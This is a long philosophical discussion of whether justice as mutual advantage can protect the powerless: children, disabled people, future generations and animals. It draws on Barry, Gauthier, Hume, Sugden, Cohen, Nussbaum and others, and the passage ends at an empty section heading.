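In *Don't Shoot The Trumpeter*, Barry (1979) also objected that Braithwaite and his rivals all tried to distribute utility, the satisfaction each musician gets, when they should have been distributing opportunity. If the neighbours are dividing up the chance to play, it is hard to see why Luke should get fewer evenings because his ears are sensitive. Barry later took the same view of what the living should leave to their successors.

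### Paying people for what they could do to you

The musicians illustrate Barry's first charge against justice as mutual advantage, that it rewards threats. The stakes are often higher than in their case. Nielsen (1994), in *Justice as a Kind of Impartiality*, points out that people who face starvation might rationally settle for subsistence wages, and that a very poor family might gain by sending its children to work in harsh conditions. Someone desperate enough might even gain by selling himself into slavery. Each of these bargains can leave both sides better off than no bargain would, but Nielsen thinks they are plainly unjust.

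A defender can say that the strong would never gain from driving such hard bargains, because the weak would break the agreements. Nielsen calls this a "rather chancy empirical claim", since a dominant class can be secure for a long time.

Gauthier had a better answer, because his proviso measures gains from the no-interaction baseline, so Matthew could not profit from his power to annoy. Barry thought that a theory founded on self-interest could not adopt this correction. In a passage that Nielsen quotes, he wrote that if an agreement ignored bargaining power, people with more power than their share reflected would have "an incentive to seek to upset it". In the example of the two farmers, A had such an incentive, since A gained more from enslaving B than from fair cooperation.

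Barry also asked where a fair baseline could come from. In *Do Countries Have Moral Obligations?*, a lecture on world poverty, Barry (1980) examined what he then called justice as reciprocity, which covered keeping contracts, exchanging equal value for equal value, and doing one's part in a joint enterprise. He argued that none of these is sufficient by itself. A contract transfers property that the parties must already own, and a fair price matters only if the seller has a right to the goods. If I steal your bicycle and sell it back to you, Barry asked, "how much credit do I get for not overcharging you?" Even a claim of mutual benefit requires some view of what each party would have without cooperation.

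James Buchanan's starting point requires no prior rights, but it rewards people for their power to take things from others. Barry thought that only a more basic principle of justice could provide a baseline that excludes threats.

### Terms that depend on the balance of power

A truce also tends to lapse when one side becomes stronger. Suppose Matthew's hearing becomes more sensitive and he starts to dislike the din as much as Luke does. By Braithwaite's method, Matthew's share falls from 26 evenings to 22. Luke now has a reason to reopen the agreement, although neither man has broken it or become any more deserving.

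Barry turned this worry into a general test. According to Cross (2001), in *A Theory of Impartial Justice*, Barry asked what motive people have for behaving justly, what makes a set of rules just, and how the two answers fit together. In justice as mutual advantage, the motive is self-interest and the just rules are those that benefit everyone. Barry thought self-interest stops supporting the rules as soon as the agreement is in force, because each person can then gain by breaking them undetected.

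Gauthier replied, as he had in *Morals by agreement*, that trustworthy people do better over a lifetime. Jonathan Wolff, another contributor to the volume Cross was reviewing, added that a society can survive a few cheats. Whether cheating would spread far enough to destroy it depends on the facts, so Barry could not show by argument alone that the arrangement must fail.

These are good replies to the charge that people will cheat, but they do less to answer the point about shifts in power. A trustworthy person keeps her agreements, but when one expires, or when circumstances change enough to justify new talks, she can openly use any strength she has gained to demand better terms. If the other party has become so weak that she no longer wants a deal, she can decline to make one without damaging her reputation for keeping agreements.

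Wolff also wondered why a theory of justice should say anything about motives. Cross answers on Barry's behalf that justice is supposed to get people to do things that self-interest would not, so a theory must state what is just and connect it with a motive people can have. Barry conceded that justice as mutual advantage is a "kind of justice", since it puts some limits on conduct. Cross thinks this concession is purely verbal, like agreeing that a child's plastic hammer is a hammer.

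### Why Barry rejected rough equality

Barry's most serious charge is the vulnerability objection. Nielsen applies it to future generations as well as to young children, people with severe cognitive disabilities and the utterly powerless.

Future generations are an especially clear case because their weakness is permanent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*, drawing on Barry, contrasts their position with that of people alive at the same time, among whom power can shift. A despised minority, for example, may one day hold office. We can ruin the climate future generations will live in, but they can do nothing comparable to us.

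Barry thought Hume and Gauthier were wrong to conclude that justice does not apply between parties of extremely unequal power. In his view, we need the idea of justice most in these relations because people suffer the worst treatment in them. He thought that rough equality might explain why self-interested people agree on rules, but that it could not determine who has a claim to just treatment.

If rough equality is a condition of justice, a group can escape the charge of injustice by dominating others more completely. If an army occupies a country and takes the farmers' land, it may owe them justice while they still have weapons and allies. Once it has disarmed them and scattered their leaders, it no longer owes them justice, and they have no grounds to call its treatment of them unjust.

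This argument relies on considered judgements, the moral convictions we hold on reflection and expect a theory to respect. Gauthier did not accept that test, and was prepared to give up convictions he could not derive from rational choice. Barry's examples therefore cannot prove to him that his premises are false, but they can show that he has explained something other than what most people mean by justice. Nielsen writes that if it is not unjust for the strong to let the weak starve when they could easily prevent it, "then nothing is".

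Nielsen's conclusion is more conciliatory than Barry's. He thinks justice consists in giving equal weight to everyone's legitimate interests, and that contractarians explain why acting justly is usually in a person's own interest. On this reading, Gauthier can give a selfish person useful reasons to keep her word, but he has no grounds for saying that she owes nothing to people who cannot benefit her in return.

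### Two theories in Rawls

Barry called Rawls the greatest political philosopher of the century but accused him of holding two theories of justice at once. According to *Someone Else's Shoes*, a review of *Theories of Justice* in the London Review of Books, Barry found the same division in Hume. In one theory, people accept rules because they gain by cooperating, while in the other, just rules do not depend on anyone's existing power or particular interests.

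The 1980 lecture shows why Barry thought the two could not be combined. The political theorist Charles Beitz had argued that Rawls's principles should apply to the whole world because trade ties national economies together. Barry replied that this argument was insufficient if justice means doing one's part in a joint enterprise. Justice of that kind requires little redistribution between countries, because the world has no common system of social security to which everyone contributes. He thought the argument was unnecessary if just principles are those people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, because then it does not matter whether they already cooperate.

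The same reasoning applies within a country. The veil hides everyone's strength and talents because Rawls thought these were morally arbitrary. If so, it seems odd to restrict the principles to people with enough strength and talent to cooperate. Yet Rawls kept Hume's circumstances of justice and set aside people with the most severe disabilities.

Barry added that self-interest would not lead to Rawls's principles even behind the veil. John Harsanyi had shown that people who did not know who they would be, and wanted only to do as well as possible, would maximize average satisfaction. They would accept a small chance of a wretched life in exchange for a large chance of a good one. Barry thought that one has to assume some idea of justice from the start to reach Rawls's concern for the worst off.

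Rawls had anticipated part of this criticism in 1958, when he said that his account had two parts. The self-interested parties, roughly equal in power, represent the situation in which people typically make claims on one another. The procedure, which binds each party in advance to general principles, represents the constraints of having a morality. He did not expect morality to follow from self-interest, and remarked that someone whose moral judgements always matched his interests "could be suspected of having no morality at all".

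This defence works if rough equality only describes a typical case. A doctor can learn about the heart by studying healthy adults without assuming that only healthy adults have hearts. But if rough equality limits where the principles apply, Barry's criticism stands, because Rawls would then be using a fact about power to decide who can claim the protection of principles that are supposed to be independent of power.

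### Rules that no one could reasonably reject

In *Theories of Justice*, Barry proposed that justice is what rational people would agree on under "conditions that do not allow for bargaining power to be translated into advantage". He took his method from Thomas Scanlon, who had suggested that moral people want to justify their conduct to others on grounds the others could not reasonably reject.

Cross identifies three premises behind the theory. The first is that human beings are fundamentally equal in moral standing. The second is that anyone who defends an unequal distribution must be able to justify it to those who get least. The third is that people are separate, so the fact that others do very well under a policy does not justify it to someone who does badly.

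Barry asks us to imagine people choosing the rules of their society. They want to advance their own aims, but they also want rules that others with the same motive could accept. They may adopt only rules that no one could reasonably reject. Barry lets them know who they are. He rejected Rawls's veil of ignorance because he thought people who did not know their own interests could not really agree. Suppose a policy benefits 95 per cent of people at the expense of the other 5 per cent. A chooser behind the veil might gamble on being in the majority. In Barry's version, the 5 per cent are present, know what the policy would do to them, and can object.

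Luke can now object to a rule that gives more evenings to whoever minds the noise less, because his dislike of noise is no reason for him to play less often. Matthew is able to make Luke's evenings miserable, but he cannot use that power under this procedure. Equal turns are the obvious alternative, though Matthew may still argue that he enjoys playing more than Luke does. That argument carries little weight if, as Barry thought, they are dividing opportunity.

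The change matters more for non-contributors. A woman with a severe disability from birth could reject a rule that provides medical care only in return for past or future work, because it leaves her without care through no fault of her own. The others could object to the cost of including her, and their objection might succeed if the cost were ruinous, but they could not dismiss her claim merely because she has nothing to trade. If she cannot speak for herself, someone else can state her objection. That person needs a good reason but, unlike an advocate in Gauthier's bargaining, does not need a contribution to offer.

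### What people now alive owe to later generations

Barry could not rely on an exchange with future people, so he started from natural resources, which nobody made. In the 1980 lecture he argued that if nobody has a special claim on something, everybody has an equal claim on it. He adapted this from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who argued that people can acquire special rights, for example by making contracts, only if they already have a general right to equal liberty. Barry admitted that Hart had not shown why the general right must be equal, but he found it hard to see how it could be unequal if it does not depend on anything people have done.

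Barry used this argument against countries that happened to have large oil reserves. It applies just as well to a generation that happens to live before the oil runs out, because people alive today did nothing to earn being born earlier.

Barry (1997) gives a fuller account in *Sustainability and intergenerational justice*. He starts from fundamental equality and adds a principle of responsibility, that people should not be worse off because of circumstances for which they are not accountable. Since nobody chooses when to be born, he concludes that it is unjust to leave later generations a planet that offers fewer opportunities than people have now. Sustainability, which he understands as indefinitely maintaining the capacity to live a good life, is therefore a necessary condition of justice between generations, not an act of generosity.

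Barry measured what we should pass on to future generations by the opportunities we leave them, because preferences adapt. Children who have never seen a living coral reef may not miss it. If we owed them only the satisfaction of their desires, we could destroy the reef without wronging them, provided they grew up wanting something else.

The standard applies per head. If a generation doubles the population and leaves the same total resources, each of its successors has half as much. Barry therefore treated population size as something people are responsible for, not as a fact of nature to which every other policy must adjust.

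Barry also had to reject the common view, stated by John Stuart Mill, that an injustice requires some "assignable person" who suffers the wrong. In a note to a later printing of *Sustainability and Intergenerational Justice*, Barry (1999) observes that this view would make injustice to future generations impossible, since "they can scarcely be regarded as assignable". We do not know who they will be, and our choices affect which people come to exist. Barry's argument needs only that some people will live then, and that their date of birth is no reason to leave them less.

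This gives future people a claim that does not depend on their having anything to offer, unlike contractarian models of saving for posterity, which appeal to some chain of advantage between generations. It does not by itself provide a way to compare a lost forest with a new medicine when judging whether opportunities have shrunk.

### Allen Buchanan on contributing and counting

The philosopher Allen Buchanan (not the economist James Buchanan) stated the disagreement more generally in "Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice" (1990). He contrasted theories that give rights only to contributors with theories that base rights on people's own characteristics. On a subject-centred view, a person may have a claim because of her needs or her capacity to live a life of her own, even if she can neither benefit nor threaten anyone. Nielsen groups him with Barry and the philosopher Will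 Kymlicka because all three held that the mutual-advantage approach is not a theory of justice.

Allen Buchanan's term "reciprocity" covers more than Gauthier's theory. Someone may keep to fair terms out of a sense of fairness rather than for personal gain, and still believe that only contributors deserve a share. Such a person would never cheat a partner but could entirely exclude the woman with the lifelong disability. So replacing self-interest with a better motive does not solve the problem if contribution still determines who is included.

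Barry rejected this intermediate position as well. According to Cross, Barry argued that mutual advantage can produce unfair arrangements, which a desire to act fairly cannot support. A fair-minded person who notices that the rules are unfair has a reason to change them.

Whether someone can contribute also depends on arrangements that other people choose. A man who uses a wheelchair may be unable to work in an office with stairs but produce a great deal in one with a lift. If only contributors have claims of justice, he has no such claim to the lift until he contributes, and he cannot contribute without it. Gauthier's allowance for talents that society has suppressed would help him if the lift costs less than he would produce. On a subject-centred view, his claim to be considered does not depend on that comparison.

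### Whether "reasonable" assumes the conclusion

Barry's critics doubted that his test could do what he wanted. Richard Arneson argued that it amounts to telling people to follow whichever moral rules have the best moral reasons behind them, which nobody would deny and which settles nothing. Albert Weale called the imaginary agreement an "unnecessary theoretical epicycle". He thought a contract should sometimes produce surprising conclusions that go beyond its assumptions, but Barry seemed to get out only the equality he had put in.

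Barry answered that the agreement was only a way of organising the argument. He gave the parties a common standard of reasonableness because they could not reach agreement without one. Cross finds this answer unhelpful by itself but says that the theory's other commitments give the standard some content. Barry held that no conception of the good life is certain enough to impose on people who reject it. His parties therefore cannot reject a rule merely because it does not favour their religion or their ideal of excellence. They have to argue from everyone's equal standing.

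This narrows the range of acceptable rules without settling every case. It clearly excludes letting someone die of neglect because she is weak, but it does not determine how much a health service should spend on one patient's last year of life when the same money would treat many others. A contractarian can fairly say that Gauthier's formula gives exact shares, though it gives nothing to a person who cannot contribute.

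Matt Matravers made the more basic complaint that justice as impartiality has force only for people who already accept fundamental equality. Barry agreed, and by Cross's account he was content to show people what follows if they accept it. He had written in *Justice as Impartiality* that it was absurd to expect a theory to "pick people up by the scruff of the neck" and make them behave justly whatever their beliefs or inclinations. *The Good, the Bad, and the Impartial* (2009), a review, argues that Barry fails in his larger aim of offering "a universally valid case in favour of liberal egalitarian principles". It is hard to call a case universally valid if it starts from a premise that some people reject.

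Gauthier avoided that premise, but avoiding it gives him no advantage in the cases Barry cared about most. Barry's appeal to equality will not motivate a powerful person who is indifferent to others, but Gauthier gives her no reason to spare the powerless either. Barry can at least say that she acts unjustly, and other people can act on that judgement. Whether impartial reasons motivate anyone is a question about human psychology.

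### Who has to be able to reject the rules

If no one may reasonably reject a just rule, we must first decide whose objections count. We cannot use this test of reasonable rejection to decide that, because we need the answer before we can apply it.

Barry's wide conception of justice included all human beings, living and future. In the note about Mill, he says that it rules out obligations to non-human animals and to nature, though he did not think people could treat them however they liked. In the same essay he distinguished justice, which concerns the distribution of vital interests among human beings, from a wider range of ethical conduct, and he thought it wrong to regard nature solely as something to exploit. He quoted G. E. Moore, who imagined two worlds that nobody will ever see, one exceedingly beautiful and the other a heap of filth, and asked whether the beautiful one would still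 be better.

Barry criticised Hume for placing the weak outside justice and leaving them to the laws of humanity, but he himself placed animals outside justice and left them to the rest of ethics. He needs a reason for limiting justice to human beings that does not rest simply on power.

One candidate is rationality, but it would exclude newborn babies and people with advanced dementia, whom Barry wanted to protect, as well as most animals. The capacity to suffer would protect these people, but it would also bring in cattle and pigs. Membership of the human species gives the result he wanted, though it is not obvious why species should matter more than strength. The species criterion would also leave out Hume's weaker creatures, who can reason but are not human, and many readers regard them as the clearest victims of Hume's theory.

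Barry could reply that every theory of justice has to say whom it covers, and that uncertainty about animals casts no doubt on the claims of a disabled child. Gauthier had to say whom his theory covers too, and he included only those who are worth bargaining with. This reply is sound but limited. Barry has good grounds for denying that weakness excludes anyone, but he explains less fully what qualifies someone for inclusion.

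### Weale's attempt to combine the two

Albert Weale later argued that Barry was wrong to force a choice between advantage and impartiality. *Democratic Justice and the Social Contract* (2013) describes a contract among people who want to benefit from cooperation, reason together about the terms, and have roughly equal bargaining power. Weale models it partly on communities that manage a shared fishery or irrigation system under rules they made themselves. When nobody is strong enough to dictate terms, each has to offer reasons the others can accept, and the bargain may look much like an impartial settlement.

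The example of the musicians gives this some support. When both men dislike the din, Braithwaite's method gives them 22 evenings and 21, which is about what an impartial judge would choose. Equal power produces much of the impartiality that Barry attributed to a moral motive, and people need not be especially moral for this to happen. That is an advantage for anyone designing institutions.

But Weale's contract depends on rough equality, a condition that Barry refused to make a requirement of justice. If rough equality is a fact about some groups, the contract covers those groups and omits anyone in them who cannot bargain as a rough equal. A fishing village may share its catch fairly among the boat owners and leave a disabled neighbour with nothing. If rough equality is instead something that societies ought to bring about, for example by giving every adult a vote, Weale needs a reason why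 the strong should give up their advantage. Mutual advantage cannot supply that reason, because the strong would often lose, so he would have to take it from impartiality. Even then, a vote gives no bargaining power to infants or the unborn, who would still depend on others to take up their claims.

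## The reply that the excluded are owed humanity, not justice

A defender of justice as mutual advantage can accept that some people fall outside justice and still hold that we have moral duties to them, because justice is only one part of morality. A man who lets his baby starve does something terrible whether or not we call it unjust, and the baby's inability to offer anything in return does not excuse him.

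Hume gave this reply about his weaker creatures, but Gauthier could not, because he was unable to appeal to sympathy. Its value depends on how strong the duties of humanity are and who is owed them.

### Natural obligations

Hume had already discussed such duties in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He held that we call an action virtuous when the thought of it pleases us in a particular way, and that we are obliged to perform it when neglecting it would displease us in the same way. He also held that every virtue needs a natural motive besides the wish to be virtuous. A father cares for his child out of affection, and we blame him for neglect because it shows that he lacks this affection. Someone who helps strangers in distress acts from humanity.

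Repaying a loan is harder to explain. The lender may be an enemy, or a miser who will never use the money, and no natural feeling prompts us to give it back. Hume concluded that this duty, like the other rules about property and promises that we call justice, comes from human conventions.

Sugden argues that duties of humanity and duties of justice differ only in what causes the feelings behind them. He thinks it safe to assume that Hume considered a father's duty to care for his children as strict as a debtor's duty to repay. Hume also wrote that a rich man has a moral obligation to give people in need "a share of his superfluities", and Sugden doubts that he meant optional charity. In eighteenth-century Britain, the law required every parish to relieve its destitute inhabitants and care for pauper children, and local property taxes paid for this relief and care. Hume may have seen the system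 as putting an obligation of humanity into law.

This reply is Sugden's first answer to Vanderschraaf, who raises the vulnerability objection against Hume. Sugden adds that Hume was explaining why people feel bound by the rules they call just, not trying to discover what justice really is, and that an explanation of those feelings need not cover every other moral feeling.

### What makes a rule a convention

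Hume thought the rules of justice began as conventions, which people can reach without promising anything, as two men rowing a boat fall into the same stroke. Sugden reconstructs the idea with the help of the philosopher David Lewis's work on game theory. A rule is a convention in Hume's sense if it meets four conditions:

- Everyone follows the rule.
- Everyone expects everyone else to follow it.
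- Each person prefers to follow it, provided that everyone else does.
- Each person prefers life with everyone following the rule to life with no such rule.

Everyone must also have reason to believe that these things are true, and that others have reason to believe them too. Driving on the left in Britain is an example. A driver who expects others to keep left wants to keep left herself, and all drivers are better off than they would be with no rule about sides.

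The last condition is the requirement of mutual advantage. None of the four conditions refers to morality, so Sugden appeals to resentment to explain why breaking a convention seems wrong. If someone deliberately harms me by breaking a rule I had good reason to expect him to keep, I resent it, and bystanders who keep the rule themselves sympathise with me. Over time, people come to regard keeping the rule as a duty.

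### Helping people who cannot repay

Sugden applies this to a custom in some British working-class communities before the welfare state. When a worker was sick or injured, the others took up a collection for him. In Sugden's model, a worker loses his good standing if he fails to give when he should, and he gets no help if he falls ill before he has contributed again.

Suppose ten neighbours have such a custom, and one of them, chosen by chance, falls ill each week. Nine earn wages and the tenth can never work. Each earner gives £5 to a sick neighbour, and a pound is worth three times as much to someone who is ill as to someone who is earning. An earner is ill one week in ten and then gets £40 from the other eight earners. That is worth £120 to him, or £12 a week on average. If the earners help only one another, he pays £5 in eight weeks out of ten, which averages £4 a week, so his net gain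 is £8 a week. If they also help the tenth neighbour, he pays an average of £4.50 a week and his net gain is £7.50.

All nine earners therefore do better with a custom that includes the tenth neighbour than with no custom. Sugden accepts that such a rule, which always counts people who cannot contribute as in good standing, meets all four conditions as long as there are not too many such people. In the example, the earners' gain would disappear if six of the ten could not work.

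Vanderschraaf, who adapted Sugden's model, infers that duties to the vulnerable can be part of justice as mutual advantage. Sugden disagrees. The earners gain from one another, but they get nothing back for the 50p a week that each spends on the tenth neighbour. Sugden tests the custom by imagining it growing out of agreements between pairs of self-interested people. Two earners would agree to help each other, but neither would agree to help someone who could never help in return. The wider rule passes the fourth condition only because that condition compares it with having no rule. It would fail if the comparison were with a rule that left the tenth neighbour out.

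Sugden suggests that the earners might extend the rule to him out of habit, since it is a small step from "everyone who is well should give" to "everyone who is well should give if they can". They might also see that it would be inhumane to refuse such important help to a neighbour who cannot pay through no fault of his own.

Once they have adopted the wider rule, self-interest helps to maintain it. An earner who refuses to give when the tenth neighbour is ill saves £5, but he has a one in ten chance of falling ill the next week and losing help worth £120, an expected loss of £12. He therefore does better to pay if the collections are likely to continue. His neighbours will also think he has done wrong. Sugden writes, "What more need one ask?" He does not see what calling it a rule of justice would add.

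The custom deters any single earner from refusing to help the tenth neighbour, because the others would punish him. But if all nine agreed to stop, each would save 50p a week and none would lose his standing. Only their humanity prevents this, so the custom would not protect the tenth neighbour if they all became callous.

### Standing through other people's attachments

Andrew I. Cohen argues that the bargain itself can protect the excluded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his argument with Bob, Jane and Bob's dog, Rosko. Bob will cooperate with Jane only if she accepts duties to Rosko, and she agrees because she wants Bob's cooperation. If she then hurts Rosko, she wrongs Bob by breaking their agreement, but she also wrongs Rosko, who now has moral standing of his own.

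Crescenzo (2016) explains in a doctoral dissertation that Cohen gives primary standing to those who can take part in the agreement, and secondary standing to those for whom one party demands it and another grants it. Someone with secondary standing is still "directly owed moral consideration", even though the standing comes from someone else's demand. Secondary standing can also impose demanding obligations, since the parties might agree that animals must have room to move and chances to play, as well as freedom from cruelty.

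In a note to *Contractarianism and Interspecies Welfare Conflicts*, Cohen (2008) says that infants can have this kind of standing too. The argument would also cover a disabled son whose mother refuses to deal with people who mistreat him. Unlike Hume's appeal to humanity, it can give even an indifferent person a reason to behave well. Jane has a reason to treat Rosko well as long as she wants to work with Bob, even if she doesn't care about Rosko.

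Cohen has to give up Gauthier's assumption that the parties bargain without regard for one another's interests or anyone else's. Gauthier made this assumption to stop people from exploiting others' affections. If Jane knows how much Bob loves Rosko, she can ask for a larger share of their earnings in return for leaving the dog alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Susan Dimock thinks this danger is greatest for women, because most cultures train them to put other people's welfare first. The mother may get her son his standing, but she may have to accept worse terms for herself in return. On the other side, the entry cites Donald Hubin's argument that people who care about others will not keep a bargain designed for people who don't.

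Jan Narveson draws a narrower boundary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he gave two reasons for accepting morality: other people could prey on us, and everyone can gain by cooperating. People who can neither harm us nor work with us give us neither reason. By Cohen's account, Narveson holds that animals have at most indirect moral status, mainly as property. On this view, if Jane hurts Bob's animal, Rosko, she wrongs only Bob.

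The difference matters most when the owner is the one doing the harm. If Rosko is only Bob's property, Bob does not wrong him by beating him. Cohen's view allows Rosko a complaint against Bob only if someone else has demanded that Bob also accept duties to Rosko, since the agreement between Bob and Jane gives duties to Jane. Likewise, when a child's parents are cruel, other people must demand protection for him, because the parents who would normally demand it are the ones harming him.

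### Unequal standing

Cohen accepts that standing of this kind comes in degrees. In the 2008 article he measures it by how many people have duties to a creature, what those duties cover and how strict they are. He expects human bargainers to favour humans and to discount the welfare of some or all animals. They may owe nothing directly to a Gila monster, for example, but still forbid wiping out the species, because the lizard's saliva contains compounds useful in treating diabetes.

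Cohen (2016) defends this result in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*. He argues that a contract can give human persons equal standing in some respects and many animals enough standing to require decent treatment. It may also give some beings more standing than others, but he denies that this must lead to the oppression egalitarians fear.

Most people already accept some of this inequality, since they think it worse to kill a child than a mouse. Inequality between human beings is harder to accept. Cohen's method could give different protection to two women with the same severe disability and the same needs if one has a large and influential family and the other has nobody. The bargainers might agree to treat all disabled people alike, because that is simpler or because they care about all of them, but the theory does not require them to.

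### Kindness without rights

Someone with a claim to kindness but no rights would lose any secure hold on their possessions. In the *Enquiry* (Hume Texts Online), Hume wrote of the weaker creatures that "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions", and that only our compassion restrains us.

Hume's *Treatise* shows how much this matters. He remarked there that if benevolence were the basis of property, a man would have to leave others with hardly more than he would have to give them. Suppose one of the creatures has ten sacks of grain and needs four. On Hume's view, a humane person would leave it four, and perhaps a little more, because taking something away is crueller than not giving it. A rule of property would protect all ten, so the creature could also save for a bad year, lend to a friend or refuse an offer.

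Kindness also lets the stronger party decide what is good for the weaker one. Pollock (2016), in *Hume and the Problem of Paternalism*, asks when humanity is enough for such creatures. A kind master may feed them well and choose their work, homes and companions for what he believes is their benefit. They can reason, so they may have plans of their own, but they have no right to carry them out.

Sugden's example of the parishes is a good answer to part of this. A duty of humanity can take the form of a tax and a legal entitlement, and the taxpayer has to pay whether or not he feels pity. A humane society can also give disabled people enforceable rights to property and to a say in their own care. Hume's description of the creatures does not allow for such rights, but Sugden bases his case on the *Treatise*, which he considers the deeper work. But the strong can still repeal these laws without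 losing anything they value, unless they value the welfare of the people the laws protect.

### People whom nobody loves

Hume's comments on benevolence make that difficulty worse. He denied that people have any love of mankind as such. He thought we care most about ourselves, then about our relations and friends, and least about strangers, and that our sense of duty follows the same order. We even blame a man who puts a stranger before his family. So even if a father's duty to his child is as strict as a debt, it does not follow that anyone has an equally strict duty to someone else's child.

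Hume used the weakness of benevolence to explain why we need justice. Rules of property protect an owner against everyone, "in every possible case", while benevolence towards him is weak in some people and "in most persons, must absolutely fail". A person whom nobody loves needs a rule that does not depend on affection as much as a property owner does. Taylor (2015), in *Justice, Sympathy and the Command of our Esteem*, finds that in the *Treatise* sympathy comes to extend to everyone covered by the rules of justice. That helps strangers whom the rules cover, but people who are not covered still depend on the partial feelings that the rules were meant to correct.

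Hume could reply that duty does not always require affection. He thought that a person who lacks a common human feeling may hate himself for it and, from a sense of duty, do what the feeling would have prompted. He also thought that any creature's suffering affects us when we see it up close. An unloved patient may therefore get good care from a conscientious nurse, but good care is less likely in an institution that few outsiders visit.

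Cohen's argument has a similar gap, because somebody has to demand protection for the patient. In the PhilArchive abstract of her 2013 article, Julia Tanner calls secondary standing "counterintuitive and fragile". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people may protect only the animals they like, and only when doing so does not conflict with their other interests. According to Crescenzo, Cohen accepts that favoured animals may get more protection, but thinks this does not affect his thesis, which is only that animals can have standing in a contract. That is a fair defence of the thesis, but the patient's protection still depends on somebody demanding it.

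Crescenzo also describes two arguments by the philosopher Peter Carruthers that would help her more. Carruthers holds that only rational agents have moral standing in their own right, but that we should treat all human beings as if they had it. First, no sharp line separates an adult of low intelligence from one with a severe cognitive disability, so a rule that excluded the second would endanger the first. Second, many people would find it psychologically impossible to obey a rule that denied standing to their own children or ageing parents, and it would make society unstable.

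The argument about blurred lines protects even people whom nobody loves, since anyone who might be wrongly classed with them has an interest in their safety. It offers less protection where the line is easy to see. Carruthers thinks the line between human beings and animals is sharp enough to leave animals out, and Hume's weaker creatures, as a separate species, would be just as easy to exclude.

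### Hume and the Americas

Hume remarked that Europeans in the Americas had thrown off even the restraints of humanity. This casts doubt on the view that humanity will protect people whom justice does not cover, because compassion did not hold the Europeans back once they imagined that the people there were too weak to have rights.

The Europeans may still have had duties of humanity that they broke, just as people break rules of justice, and Hume could still condemn them for cruelty. But his account ties rights to the power to resist, and it leaves the people who would gain from denying those rights to judge who has them. A conqueror can then excuse his robbery by wrongly deciding that his victims are helpless. He would not have that excuse if their rights did not depend on their strength.

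Sugden can answer that Hume was explaining moral feelings, not giving anyone permission to conquer. An account of how people come to feel bound by rules of property may be correct even if it is uncomfortable. Hume also described the boundaries of justice widening as separate societies find it useful to deal with one another, so on his account trade could bring Native Americans within them, provided they had something to trade.

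For those who had nothing, Hume still had a standard that did not depend on what the settlers happened to feel. He thought we judge a person's feelings against their usual strength in human nature, and disapprove of anyone who falls far below it. A whole colony could therefore be vicious even if nobody in it felt guilty. But people usually feel little for strangers, so a massacre violates this standard much more clearly than taking people's land and leaving them enough to live on.

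## Attempts to bring non-contributors into the bargain

Several philosophers have tried to show that self-interested people would include non-contributors in the bargain, so that nobody's share would have to depend on kindness. They were answering the vulnerability objection, which Eva Kittay and Martha Nussbaum had pressed on behalf of disabled people and their caregivers.

### Disabled people and their carers

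Kittay, whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, objected that liberal theories of justice begin with an imaginary association of free and independent equals. As Beaudry explains in *Disability and Contractual Expectations*, critics like Kittay argue that everyone depends on others at some time, which a theory about independent adults leaves out. Such a theory also leaves out the people, mostly women, who do the caring. Silvers and Francis (2005), in *Justice through Trust*, report Kittay's point that a society that treats disabled people as an underclass may push their carers into it too. A mother who gives up her job to look after her disabled son may work longer hours than any of her neighbours, but bargainers who count only the benefits they receive would see both her and her son as non-contributors.

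Nussbaum traced the exclusion to the way contract theorists set up the choice of principles. If people join for their own advantage, and each works out that advantage for herself, they will design principles that suit people who can state and calculate their interests. They will also apply those principles in favour of people whose cooperation benefits them. Silvers and Francis compare this to architects designing a building without consulting wheelchair users. The building may have no entrance that wheelchair users can use, and even if the plans include a side door without steps, the staff may later keep it locked for security.

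Nussbaum thought that contract theorists treat who chooses the principles and whom the principles protect as a single question. A woman with a profound intellectual disability cannot negotiate, but it does not follow that she has no claims. A trustee could negotiate for her, but Nussbaum feared that he would put his own interests first, since he is also a party to the contract. If he accepts less care for her in a deal that also lowers his taxes, nobody can tell whether he has betrayed her without an independent idea of what the others owe her. Nussbaum therefore started from entitlements instead of a procedure, and proposed that a just society must bring everyone to a threshold level of certain basic capabilities.

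A contractarian can correct some exclusions without changing the theory, because they rest on false beliefs. Beaudry gives the example of excluding Native Americans because they were supposedly primitive. But people with severe intellectual disabilities may really lack the abilities that contractors need, in which case correcting false beliefs would not bring them in.

Van Schoelandt (2022), in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, distinguishes three charges made by critics: that a mutual-advantage theory cannot protect the vulnerable, that it protects them only if circumstances happen to be right, and that it probably will not protect them. The first is the easiest to answer, because a single example of self-interested people sharing with a disabled neighbour would refute it. The example would not show that such sharing is guaranteed, or even common.

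### Insurance against disability

The philosopher Lawrence Becker defended contract theory with an argument from prudence. According to Silvers and Francis, he argued that rational, self-interested bargainers would provide for the possibility that they, or people they love, will become disabled. He started from self-interest because people disagree deeply about what makes a life good, and rational self-interest is the most inclusive common ground they have.

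Suppose at any time one worker in a hundred cannot work because of an injury. If the other 99 each pay £200 a year, they can give the injured worker £19,800. A worker who fears destitution more than she would miss £200 gains by joining, even if she never makes a claim. The argument assumes that people dislike risk. Silvers and Francis point out that bargainers who enjoy a gamble might prefer rules that favour the strong, in the hope of being strong themselves.

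An injured worker with insurance can demand her money as a matter of justice rather than hope for kindness, although she can no longer produce anything or threaten anyone. Van Schoelandt observes that the benefits of justice include the fulfilment of contracts, so justice must require insurance companies to pay out. The worker's position is like that of Gauthier's retired farmer, who paid for his pension while he was strong.

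A person severely disabled from birth never had the chance to buy an insurance policy. Her parents could have bought one, since couples do not usually know whether their child will be disabled, and Becker's bargainers care about their families. This would provide for many children, but not for those whose parents were indifferent or could not afford the premiums.

The scheme also depends on people not knowing who will need it. If a blood test at age 20 revealed who would later become disabled, those with good results would do better to insure only one another. Workers who expect AI to replace them could insure against that too, but only while they can still pay premiums and others still share the risk.

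Nussbaum thought self-interest too uncertain a foundation for justice, and doubted that "the rabbit of justice can really be pulled out of the hat". Becker's argument does refute the charge of impossibility, and it makes protection fairly likely for people who become disabled after they have joined. But an insurer is certain to lose money on someone whose disability is already known when the bargaining starts.

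### Widening the idea of a contribution

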